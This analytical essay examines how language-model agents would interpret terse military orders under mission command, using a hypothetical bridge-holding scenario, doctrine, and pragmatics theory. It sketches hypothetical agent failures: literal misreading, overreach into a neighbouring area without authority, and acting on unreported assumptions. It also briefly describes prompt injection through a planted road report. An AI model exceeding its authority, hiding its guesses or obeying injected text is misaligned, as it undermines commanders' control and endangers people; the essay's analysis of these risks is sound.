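# Language-model agents and commander's intent under mission command

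## Mission command and the agent that receives the order

Under mission command, superiors state the purpose and the result they want, and subordinates choose the method. The commander's intent is central to this approach. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, and it guides subordinates when the plan stops working. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) report in *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter on how soldiers work with robots, that the armed forces of the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all profess mission command, and that NATO has made it the alliance's philosophy of command.

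Mission command depends heavily on whoever reads the order. An officer who receives a one-sentence order has to work out much that it leaves out, and armies spend years training officers to do so. Armed forces now also use software built around large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Some officers want to give this software equally short orders. It is an open question whether the software would work out what the commander wants, as a trained officer would, or whether it would follow the order too literally, exceed its authority or fill the gaps with guesses.

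### From Prussia to the present manuals

The usual history begins with Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, August von Gneisenau and later Helmuth von Moltke looked for a way to command large armies over wide battlefields. *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), a US Army manual, traces the Army's own approach to these reformers' realisation that commanders in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff did, but could use that knowledge only if they had the authority to decide. Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to name the objective and the specific missions and leave tactical detail to subordinates. After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888. It is called *Auftragstaktik* in German, which roughly means "mission tactics".

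Practice was less consistent than this account suggests. The historian David Stahel, whose argument the Australian Army Research Centre has reviewed, finds no golden age of *Auftragstaktik*. Prussian and later German forces understood it in varied ways, where they adopted it at all. Modern armies have the same trouble. In a 2019 US Army article on the coming manual, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it". General Stephen Townsend added that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". A comparison between a machine and "a trained officer" should therefore account for how often real officers fall short of doctrine.

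One American example of the method is Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of 4 April 1864. Grant wrote that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged. He set no plan of campaign, preferring to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but asked to see Sherman's plan. Sherman answered on 10 April, restating the aim in his own words and saying he would therefore keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Armies now call such a reply a backbrief, in which a subordinate tells the commander, before acting, how they will carry out the order.

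ADP 6-0 replaced two manuals from 2012. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explained in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had by then been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and the supporting computer systems. The revision kept the term only for the approach. No newer edition seems to have replaced ADP 6-0, although the Army has kept adding to its command doctrine. Stenson (2026) presents one addition, on command posts, in *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes*.

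### The principles

The US Army lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

Competence comes first because commanders delegate according to what they have seen a subordinate do. Trust grows from shared experience and must be mutual, since subordinates will use their initiative only if they expect the commander to stand behind the result. Shared understanding means a common grasp of the situation, the problem and the purpose. It starts with doctrine and schooling, and it decays unless people keep talking. In mission orders, commanders state what to achieve and why, with few instructions on how. The Army tells them to leave out whatever standing procedures already cover or the force commonly understands. The orders are therefore deliberately short, and a reader without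 that common background will lack information that an officer takes as understood.

Disciplined initiative is the most demanding of the seven principles, and the Army makes it a duty. Subordinates follow their orders until they see that the orders no longer suit the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. Before departing from an order, they weigh whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. If there is time, they first tell the commander what has changed and what they recommend. If there is no time or no contact, they must act. If they are unsure whether to call first or seize a brief opportunity, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent. Risk acceptance is the commander's corresponding responsibility, and it includes backing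 subordinates who make good-faith mistakes in training.

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) has the same seven principles, with small changes of wording, and adds an eighth, verification, under which the commander keeps checking how subordinates plan and carry out the mission because the commander remains responsible for the outcome. *Command* is also blunter about intent, stating that mission command is impossible without an expressed commander's intent. This is sound, because freedom to choose a method makes sense only in relation to a known aim. A subordinate given tasks but no aim has neither detailed instructions nor a basis for choosing a method.

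Australian doctrine also places mission command at one end of a spectrum, with prescriptive command, which relies on detailed orders, central decisions and strict compliance, at the other. Commanders move between the two. Before the attack on Hamel in 1918, the Australian general John Monash wanted tanks to lead but gave way to subordinates who preferred to lead with infantry behind a rolling barrage. Once the battle began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders. The Australian Defence Force advises more detail for an inexperienced team and tighter control where trust is low, and it considers that offensive cyber operations usually need prescriptive command. Under this doctrine, commanders can therefore handle any unproven subordinate, human or machine, by writing fuller orders and checking more often. This causes delay, since subordinates who depend on detailed direction have to wait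 for more of it whenever events make the plan out of date.

People disagree about how many of these principles a machine could satisfy. Hepworth and colleagues assessed the principles that Western forces share and marked several "Yes and No" for machines, because the answer depends on what the machine can do, what role it has, and how that role fits with the roles of the people around it. They did not test this assessment.

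### Intent and the three kinds of task

In American doctrine a commander's intent may have three parts. The purpose is broader than the reason given for a unit's own mission, because it connects the unit's work to what the higher commander is trying to achieve. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as control a piece of ground. The end state is the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over, covering friendly troops, the enemy, the terrain and civilians. Australian doctrine uses "method" instead of key tasks, for a similar short description of what the force has to accomplish. The US Army wants the whole statement to be a brief paragraph that soldiers two echelons (levels of command) down can remember.

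The mission statement is separate and more specific. It states who, what, when, where and why, but seldom how. In one example from the Center for Army Lessons Learned's planning handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a brigade secures a named route by a set time so that humanitarian supplies can move.

When staffs turn an order into a plan, they sort the work into specified, implied, and essential tasks. Specified tasks are stated in the order. Implied tasks are not stated, but the unit must do them to carry out the specified ones. The Sri Lanka Navy, whose definitions are especially clear, leaves out routine work and standing procedures, which keeps the list from growing indefinitely. Essential tasks are the specified or implied tasks that define success.

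Marine Corps University's *3-10 Implied Tasks* gives students the specified task of being prepared to shift the main effort to stability operations in Tunisia. The sample answer derives two implied tasks, which are to position forces so that they can make the shift immediately and to be ready to provide humanitarian assistance at once. Neither appears in the specified task, so an officer has to infer them from what carrying it out would require. In the companion exercise, *3-11 Essential Tasks*, students identify the tasks that must succeed for the commander's purpose to succeed, and these make up the mission statement. Identifying implied and essential tasks is part of mission analysis, a planning step that researchers can also treat as a measurable skill.

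### The bridge at Arden

Suppose a battalion commander sends a company this order: "Hold the bridge at Arden until 0600 so that the relief convoy can cross."

The sentence contains most of a mission statement. It gives the receiving company a task, a place, a time limit and a reason, but no method. The one specified task is to hold the bridge until 0600.

A trained subordinate infers more from the order. The convoy has to cross, so the road over the bridge must stay passable, and the guard must be able to move any barricade quickly. If the bridge is damaged, the commander needs to hear at once, because someone may have to find the convoy another route. The company must also not destroy the bridge. A unit ordered to deny a crossing to the enemy may well blow it up rather than lose it, but here that would wreck the operation, and only the last clause of the order rules it out. The subordinate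 will also post sentries and test the radios, but these tasks are routine and need not be listed. The essential task, partly specified and partly implied, is to keep a usable crossing in friendly hands.

Even a careful reader can't tell from the order whether the company should stay past 0600 if the convoy is late. The purpose is a reason to stay, but the commander may have chosen 0600 because another unit needs the company at 0630. An officer with a working radio asks the commander before 0600.

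### How a language-model agent handles an order

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers place it inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to reach its user. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, describes the same arrangement as a model plus "scaffolding" in the opinion piece *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*.

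Imagine that the company at Arden has such an agent, with access to a camera on the bridge, a message channel and a few uncrewed vehicles. It would work through the order like this:

1. The harness puts together a text containing standing instructions, the order, a description of each tool and any recent reports.
2. The model processes that text and proposes an action, for instance to fetch the latest picture from the camera.
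3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
4. The model processes the longer text and proposes the next action. The loop repeats until the model produces a final report or the harness stops it at some limit of time or cost.

The model interprets an order using only its training and the text it is given. A captain who sat through yesterday's briefing remembers that the colonel was worried about the bridge's north span, but the agent knows this only if someone wrote it down and the harness passed it on. Even a very good model cannot ask the commander to clarify an order before acting if the harness has no tool for reaching the commander. Engineers can also put limits in the harness. Nichols relies on guardrails, kill switches and tool limits to contain the agents he runs at home as a hobby. When an agent misreads an order, the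 cause may be the model, the harness or the order itself.

Competence is harder to judge in an agent than in a lieutenant. Nichols cites results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A colonel who has watched a lieutenant manage something difficult will assume the lieutenant can handle easier things, but that inference fails with an agent. Nichols proposes certifying agents task by task instead. He also notes that commanders can retrain, relieve or punish an officer, while an agent has no career to lose, so the commander bears the whole burden. He adds that many agents may run on copies of one model, so a single flaw can show up in all of them at once.

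### Where US forces use such systems

The language models that US forces widely use as of December 2026 are assistants, which answer questions and draft text for a person who then decides. Nichols reported in August that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for generative AI, had gained 1.5 million users in six months. That figure doesn't measure how well the models interpret orders.

The Army's doctrine writers also use language models. In the US Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (February 2026), their director, Richard Creed, promised that people would review every line a model produces. Such review is needed because a model had based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, and the user caught the error only because he or she knew the subject. Task & Purpose reported that the same tools were going out to doctrine authors at other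 Army centres, including the intelligence centre at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank of Army Cyber Command said in October that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

There is much less evidence of pilots, in which a unit tries out agents under a commander's orders. Nichols argues for starting some, which suggests that he knew of few or none. He would give half a dozen officers an agentic unit each for a year, with ten humans per unit and agents doing everything else. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. His own experience comes from running agents on home computers to search for underpriced hardware, and he concedes that it does not carry over to combat. He also mentions Sea Hunter, an uncrewed vessel that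 tracks submarines under sparse remote supervision and recently moved from prototype to fleet control. It is an example of a navy delegating to a machine, but he does not present it as a language-model agent.

The larger schemes are still plans. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial capability. The command would cover drones and robotics, and a new combatant command requires legislation. In *How the Army Fights* (2026), the US Army's leaders write that artificial intelligence and autonomous systems "must reach formations at scale", which is a goal rather than a report of delivery. The Defense Department must also rewrite its rules on autonomous weapons, as a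 national security memorandum ordered in June.

Because there is so little military practice to study, most experiments on how agents handle incomplete instructions come from civilian work such as software operations. These experiments can show what a model does when its instructions leave a gap, but they rarely include an enemy, a dead radio or several levels of command, so their results apply only partly to a place like Arden.

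### Three ways to get the order wrong

Literalism is carrying out the words of an order in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, the agent at Arden has orders to hold the bridge until 0600. At 0600 it pulls its vehicles off and reports the task complete, although half the convoy is still on the far bank and must now cross an unguarded bridge.

Overreach is doing more than the order authorises, in the belief that it serves the purpose. The camera shows a village across the river from which someone could fire on the convoy. The agent sends its vehicles to clear the village, which lies in a neighbouring company's area. The commander certainly wants a safer crossing, but the order gives no authority beyond the bridge, the neighbouring company may have patrols in those streets, and the radio is working. By the Army's tests for initiative, the agent should have weighed the risk to the wider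 operation and called first. The obvious cure for either of these two failures tends to make the other more likely. An agent told to keep strictly to the wording is more likely to leave at 0600, and one told to pursue the purpose is more likely to clear the village.

An agent invents an assumption when it fills a gap in an order with a guess and acts on the guess without reporting it. Suppose a shell has cracked one span of the bridge, and nobody has told the agent how heavy the convoy's trucks are. The agent assumes they are light and tells the convoy that the bridge is open, without mentioning the assumption. Guessing is not itself a fault, and planners do it constantly. The Center for Army Lessons Learned accepts an assumption that is likely to be true and necessary for planning to continue, and tells staffs to replace it with a fact as soon as possible. It also warns that an unstated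 assumption may prove more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be wrong. If the agent had said that the bridge was open to light trucks and asked how heavy the convoy's trucks were, the convoy's commander could have corrected the assumption with one reply.

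## Stated intent, unstated intent and shared background

Somebody in the brigade knew how heavy the relief convoy's trucks were, but the agent at Arden did not. Orders omit many such facts because their writers expect the reader to know them already. Researchers who study military command and those who study everyday conversation have both asked when a speaker can safely leave things out, and have reached similar answers.

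### What a commander leaves unsaid

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence scientists, divide a commander's intent into two parts in their chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006). Explicit intent is the commander's stated objective and any explanation given with it. Implicit, or unstated, intent is what the commander leaves out to save time and assumes subordinates understand. It limits what they may do without telling them what to do. In the Arden order, the explicit part is the sentence itself, and the unstated part would include keeping the guards alive and not firing on villagers. Commander and subordinates have common intent when they share one objective and a clear understanding of how to reach it.

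A mission has, in principle, endless possible solutions. Law, professional standards and ethics rule out most of them before the commander speaks, and the stated objective narrows down the rest. A few words can therefore be enough for a subordinate who accepts the same limits. If the commander can't assume that the subordinate accepts them, the commander also has to spell out what not to do. Pigeau and McCann warn that this can take a very long time, because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones.

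Commanders convey explicit intent mainly by talking about it. Subordinates pick up unstated intent by working with others and absorbing their expectations. To share the commander's intent, they also need comparable reasoning ability and a shared commitment to the mission. Pigeau and McCann consider complete common intent "probably impossible", because it would require a unit of the commander's clones. Agents running on copies of one model would be close to clones of one another, but that would not make them any more like their human commander.

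Commitment matters because people can choose to follow instructions only literally. *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) gives the example of work-to-rule, industrial action in which employees do only what their written duties require. It slows a business down because employers rely on staff to solve the many small problems that no rule covers. An agent could behave the same way without any grievance, because it lacked the shared background.

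Some evidence suggests that commanders adjust what they say to what they think others have absorbed. Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and a marked fall afterward. Pigeau and McCann suggest that the commanders had grown confident that subordinates were interpreting their intent correctly. That is plausible, but the graphs record the commanders' own estimates, and Beausang did not test whether the subordinates understood more.

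The theory also needs testing. Pigeau and McCann draw intent as a pyramid with the explicit part at the tip. The layers below are expectations from personal experience, then from military training and tradition, then from national culture. Each layer is wider and supposedly more influential than the one above. In a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008), David Bryant, Ann-Renée Blais and Joseph Baranski object that there is no prior evidence for this order of influence. They also warn that the reasoning could become circular if researchers define good command by common intent and then credit common intent with producing it. Readers can use the pyramid to sort what an order omits, but not to judge how much each omission matters.

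### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied the same problem in ordinary conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people need to do something together. Mutual knowledge requires more than both people knowing the same fact. Even if the colonel and the captain both know that the bridge's north span is weak, the colonel can safely leave this out of the order only if the colonel also believes that the captain knows it.

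People share some common ground because they belong to the same profession or culture, and some because they have been through the same events. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe how speakers fit their wording to the common ground they have built up, which grows as the conversation goes on. A short order relies on common ground in the same way. The colonel can leave out how to guard a bridge because the captain has had the same training. The captain knows from the colonel's habits how strictly he means a deadline, and from yesterday's briefing which convoy is coming. A reader who lacks any of this background learns less from the same order.

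*Implicit Communications*, an article from the Marine Corps Association, counts only three general signals from Nelson once the action at Trafalgar had begun: that England expected every man to do his duty, that the fleet should prepare to anchor at the end of the day, and that it should engage the enemy more closely. His captains needed so few because he had already taught them his way of fighting. *Short Bursts*, a Canadian article of 2025, argues that notable commanders before the 1990s never wrote separate paragraphs of intent. If that is right, their subordinates must have learned the intent in other ways, many of which are unavailable to an agent. A written statement of intent would then matter more to the agent than to a human subordinate who knows the commander well.

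Clark and Brennan also describe grounding, the process by which people check that they have understood each other. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she understood it. A contribution to a conversation therefore has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and then the other gives evidence of having understood it. They stop checking when they believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose.

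Clark and Brennan distinguish hearing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant. Soldiers use a readback, in which the receiver repeats the message, to confirm the words, and a backbrief to get evidence that the subordinate understood them. If the harness puts an order into an agent's input and the agent starts work at once, the order has only been presented, and the colonel has no evidence of what the agent took it to mean.

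Most of this research concerns small groups talking under controlled conditions. Bryant and colleagues cautioned that little of it came from large, natural settings, and that nobody knew how common ground develops inside an organisation such as the Canadian Forces. The research explains well why short orders can work, but it can't predict how often they will fail in a brigade.

### Freestone's case against natural language

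Freestone, in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, argues that ordinary language will remain a poor way to command machines however good the machines become. The argument runs as follows:

1. Natural language is ambiguous. One expression can have several meanings, whereas each symbol in a programming language has one.
2. People resolve the ambiguity with context, which includes their surroundings, their culture and what they have already said to each other.
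3. Nobody can recover the missing context from the words of a command alone.
4. Models will improve but language will not, so no one will be able to command them reliably in it when the stakes are high.

Freestone traces the ambiguity to evolution. Humans used language with both rivals and allies, so it had to serve deception and evasion as well as cooperation. Engineers designed programming languages for a machine that cooperates fully, and left out everything that depends on context. Military formats and standard vocabulary make English somewhat more like a programming language, and some researchers have tried to build fully formal languages for orders.

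The main difficulty with a mission order is usually what it leaves out, rather than the ambiguity of natural language. Freestone also covers omissions, with an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker: Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. A person concludes that Ralph lives in the same Africa as the other elephants but has his own tusks, although the sentences state neither point. Current language models make such inferences easily. A programming language avoids the need for them by requiring the programmer to foresee and state everything the machine will need. Mission command exists because commanders cannot do that. A fully explicit program for guarding the bridge would have no instruction for a cracked span unless the programmer had foreseen the crack.

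Clark's work supports the claim that language depends on context. Freestone adds in a note that ambiguity could count as a kind of context dependence, because context usually resolves it. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether a machine can get the context it needs.

Freestone's claim on that point is true but weaker than it looks, because it applies to humans as well as machines, and neither ever reads a command without background. Freestone allows that a reader may already know the unstated intent or find it in the material around the command. The paper's example, from Maarten Schadd and colleagues, is the expectation that a mission should avoid casualties. A model trained on a great deal of public writing about war has encountered that expectation many times. Freestone also concedes that further training on military tasks, jargon and doctrine would help a model interpret commands,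 and that a model able to keep learning from its users would pick up some of their tacit assumptions.

These concessions undermine the conclusion, because an order can become clearer to a reader who learns more of the background, even if the language stays the same. The concessions don't undermine the narrower claim that some of the background is private and some has never been written down.

Freestone's point about security is harder to answer. A language model receives instructions and information through the same channel, so an enemy can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads for information, an attack called prompt injection. Giving the agent more documents is the obvious remedy for missing context, but every added source is another place where an enemy might plant text. At Arden, a false road report could contain an instruction to open the barricade.

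### What a model can infer about a writer

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made an early case that language models sometimes form approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations influence the text the models produce. In this account, an author has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes a text that expresses it. The model is given only the text, but it can predict the next word better if it infers what kind of person is writing and what that person wants.

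Andreas illustrated the idea with a small experiment based on an imagined encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed both sets, including any contradictions between them. Andreas generated 10,000 documents of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small neural network to predict the text. Halfway through a document, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type documents, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

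Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable and predicted the ratings with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by fixing that unit at a high or low value.

Both experiments were far simpler than interpreting an order. The encyclopedia had three kinds of author, and the classifier had half a document to read. A mission order may be one sentence from a commander whom the model has never encountered. Andreas's examples of incoherent text came from a GPT-3 model and are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but better models still have very little text from which to infer intent.

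Probability theory shows why. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a commander has a certain intention, given the order, is proportional to two quantities multiplied together:

P(intention | order) ∝ P(order | intention) × P(intention)

The first quantity on the right is how likely it is that a commander with that intention would write this order. The second is how likely the intention was before the order arrived. A long, detailed order fits few intentions, so the reader can infer the intention mostly from the wording. When a short order fits many intentions, the reader has to rely more on prior expectations. A model's expectations come mostly from public writing, so without further information it will tend to read the order as a typical commander would have meant it. That reading will often be right, but it will go wrong where this colonel is unusual or where last night's events have changed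 what the colonel wants.

### Four layers of background at Arden

A model learns general facts in training, such as that trucks need an unbroken road, that a barricade stops friends as well as enemies, and that nobody can drive over a demolished bridge. An agent could use such facts to derive the main implied tasks in the Arden order. It could also notice that the weight of the trucks matters and that nobody has supplied it. General knowledge is enough to prevent the worst literal readings of the order, provided that the model applies it.

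The agent will also have learned much of the published doctrine in training, because armies put many of their manuals online. This would give it the Army's tests for departing from an order. But it may use another country's manual or an outdated edition, like the one behind the US Army's test question. The harness can reduce this risk by supplying the current manual with the order.

A model will seldom have seen the unit's standing procedures in training, since units write them for internal use, so someone has to provide them. At Arden, they might specify how often a guard reports, who may close the bridge to traffic and which radio channel the convoy uses. The order deliberately omits these details. Providing the procedures has a drawback because, as Freestone notes, an agent with more context also has access to more sensitive data. The procedures can also mislead. Pigeau and McCann describe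 them as brittle, meaning they work poorly outside the conditions they were written for.

The commander's habits and last conversation are the hardest to obtain. No model learns them in training. The harness could pass on the colonel's past orders and a transcript of yesterday's briefing, including the remark about the north span, but not an unrecorded comment at breakfast or a habit that the colonel's staff know well and have never put into words. The meaning of "until 0600" depends on such habits. A captain who has served under the colonel for a year may know that the colonel always expects a guard to stay until the last vehicle has crossed. An agent might find the same pattern in old orders, but only if the records also show what happened after the deadlines passed.

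Some facts are unknown to the captain too, such as a private decision by the colonel to send the company elsewhere at 0630. A fair comparison counts missing background against the agent only if a captain would have had it.

If the pyramid of intent is right, the agent starts out knowing much of what matters, because the widest layers are also the most public. But Bryant and colleagues have doubts about the pyramid, so it isn't safe to assume this. At Arden, general knowledge is enough to decide whether to keep the bridge standing, but the decision to stay or leave at 0600 may depend on one remark from the night before.

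### Long inputs and memory

Freestone describes models that learn almost everything during training, adapt to a user within a session and lose what they picked up when the session ends. Freestone says models cannot yet keep learning from each user across sessions, which researchers call continual learning. It would also be risky, because new training can make a model rapidly forget what it learned before.

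An agent can carry information from one day to the next without continual learning. Its harness can save past orders, transcripts and notes, then add them to the model's input the next morning. Models in 2026 also accept very long inputs, so the harness could include the unit's standing procedures with every order. This closes much of the gap for procedures and some of it for the colonel's habits. Freestone's description of a reset after each session is therefore accurate for the model alone but too pessimistic for an agent with a well-built harness.

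An agent may not use the right information even when it is stored. The remark about the north span might sit among a month of brigade messages and never mention the convoy or the deadline, so the agent would have to recognise that the remark affects whether heavy trucks can cross. Researchers could test this by giving agents the Arden order in three versions: one without the remark, one with the remark beside it, and one with the remark buried in the month's messages. Captains from another brigade could work from the same files. If they also missed the remark, the files would partly explain the agents' failure.

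Saved notes also go out of date. Pigeau and McCann reproduce David Noble's list of twelve kinds of knowledge that a team needs. Several can change within hours, including what other people are doing, how busy they are and whether the plan still works. A change of commander causes a bigger problem, because a year of notes on the old colonel's habits could lead the agent to confidently misread the new one.

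Even complete and current notes would not amount to common ground in Clark's sense, because the colonel also has to know what information the agent has. The colonel can judge what a captain knows from their shared career and from having seen the captain at the briefing, but may not know which files the harness loaded for the agent that morning. A backbrief would help if the agent listed the background it had relied on as well as its plan. The colonel could then see that the north span was missing from the list and mention it before the first truck arrived.

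## What a terse order implies beyond its words

Even a captain who shares all of the colonel's background has to infer what the colonel meant from the words of an order. Suppose the order to hold the bridge at Arden doesn't mention a ford a kilometre downstream. The captain might conclude that the ford is not the company's job, but perhaps the colonel wanted it held too and had only a few seconds on the radio. Linguists have a well-developed theory of how listeners choose between such readings, and researchers have tested which of these inferences language models make.

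### Grice's maxims on the radio

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation normally assume they are cooperating. Each expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and set out four maxims under it:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
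- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice worded the maxims as instructions but meant them to describe what people expect of one another. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following them can work out an implicature, something the speaker conveys beyond the literal meaning of the words. If a driver at Arden radios that he is out of fuel and hears "There's a tanker at the crossroads", he concludes that the tanker has fuel to give him, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant. If a scout reports that the ford is passable, the captain assumes that the scout has evidence for it. And if a report reads "the patrol left its position at some speed" when "withdrew" would have been enough, the odd wording suggests that the patrol ran.

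The best-studied implicatures come from the maxim of quantity. Suppose an engineer reports, "Some of the demolition charges are off the bridge." This is logically true even if all the charges are gone, but the captain infers that some remain, because an engineer who had removed them all would have said "all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature because "some" and "all" are weaker and stronger words on the same scale. The inference is stronger on some scales than on others. Cho (2026) explains in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people readily infer "not all" from "some" but infer "not hot" from "warm" much less consistently. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, for example by adding, "In fact, they all are."

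The linguist Laurence Horn separated the maxim of quantity into two halves, which can support opposite conclusions from the same omission. Someone who hears "He entered a house" infers that it was not his own house, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. Someone who hears "He broke a finger" infers that it was his own finger, because the speaker had no need to say so. If the captain reads "Hold the bridge" like the sentence about the house, he will conclude that the colonel does not want the ford held. If he reads it like the sentence about the finger, he will conclude that the order also covers whatever is too obvious to mention, such as keeping the bridge fit for trucks. Officers infer many implied tasks in this second way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such clashes among the problems for theories built on conversational principles, along with the fact that speakers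 often have other goals. The captain can't tell from the maxims alone whether the colonel left out the ford because it was unwanted or because it was obvious.

### Hints and pointing words

The colonel looks at the camera feed and says, "The barricade is still up." The sentence only describes the road, but the captain will take it as an order to clear the barricade. An agent that takes it literally will confirm that the barricade is up and leave it there. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) places requests on a scale of directness, from "Open the window" through "Can you open the window?" and "I wish we had some fresh air" to "The air feels stuffy", which names neither the action nor the window. Agents that operate phones are also prone to missing indirect requests. *ElderBench* (2026) gives the example of "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it", where the agent has to work out that it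 should change the volume.

Users increasingly expect AI systems to make this kind of inference. According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), people named the action they wanted in 62.9% of task requests in 2023, but by 2025 they more often left it implied. Some pasted in code with no instruction.

Words such as "there" and "the guns" are also difficult because what they refer to depends on the situation. A gunner who can see where the colonel is pointing can follow the order "Move the guns there," but someone who reads it in a text message can't tell which guns or what place the colonel means. An order about "the guns" sent the Light Brigade against the wrong battery at Balaclava in 1854. The agent at Arden has a camera on the bridge, while the colonel may be on a hill with a different view. If the agent picks the only guns its camera shows and the colonel meant others, the wording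 of the order won't reveal the mistake.

### When silence means less

The captain can't infer from the colonel's silence that the ford should be left alone unless the colonel knew about the ford and could easily have mentioned it. The colonel may be using an old map and not know the ford exists, or may know about it but have no time to mention it over a failing radio.

In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested how well people cope with messages shortened to save time. Their 114 participants monitored four simulated drones through a grid of 24 changing numbers. In each scene, they had about 17 seconds to spot three or four readings that turned critical, with help from a voice assistant. One version of the assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. The other adapted its alerts to what the participant had learned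 in a briefing, saying only "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3. A full alert took 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak as a short one. Participants understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and those with the terser assistant detected more problems overall.

The short alerts worked because participants had enough background to fill in what was left out. Silence was less reliable because neither assistant had time to mention every problem, so a participant who assumed that an unmentioned drone was safe would sometimes have been wrong. An officer who receives a hurried order has the same difficulty. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would handle it, because the recipients of the alerts were people.

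Time pressure may also change how people interpret what they hear. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which adults judged the sentence "Some elephants are mammals". The sentence is false only if "some" means "some but not all", and adults rejected it less often under time pressure. Other psychologists dispute that inferring "not all" from "some" takes extra effort.

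### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model quantifies this reasoning. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the version that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. To apply Bayes' rule to an order, the captain needs to know how likely the colonel would be to send it if he had a given intention. The model estimates that probability by assuming that the colonel chose the words with a listener in mind.

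Suppose the colonel wants either the bridge alone or both the bridge and the ford, and the captain considers these equally likely. The colonel can send one of two messages. "Hold the bridge" is true in both cases, because a company that holds both places is holding the bridge. "Hold the bridge and the ford" is true only if the colonel wants both. The model has three steps, in which *s* is an intention and *u* a message:

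1. An imaginary literal listener, L₀, rules out any intention that makes the message false and divides belief equally among the rest. After "Hold the bridge", each intention gets 1/2. After the longer message, "both" gets 1.
2. The speaker, S₁, prefers messages that would lead the literal listener to the right intention at little cost:

   S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

   C(u) is the cost of the message. The number α, called rationality, measures how consistently the speaker picks the most useful message. With no costs and α = 1, each message simply gets the weight from step 1. A colonel who wants the bridge alone always sends the short message, because the longer one would be false. A colonel who wants both gives the short message a weight of 1/2 and the longer one a weight of 1, and so sends the short one with probability 1/3.
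3. The pragmatic listener, L₁, who stands for the captain, reasons backward from the message to the intention:

   L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

For "bridge alone" this gives 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and for "both" it gives 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The captain therefore assigns "bridge alone" a probability of 3/4.

The literal meaning favours neither intention. The captain raises the probability of one from 1/2 to 3/4 only because the colonel could have sent the longer message and did not. Scontras and colleagues show that a speaker's choice depends on truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner.

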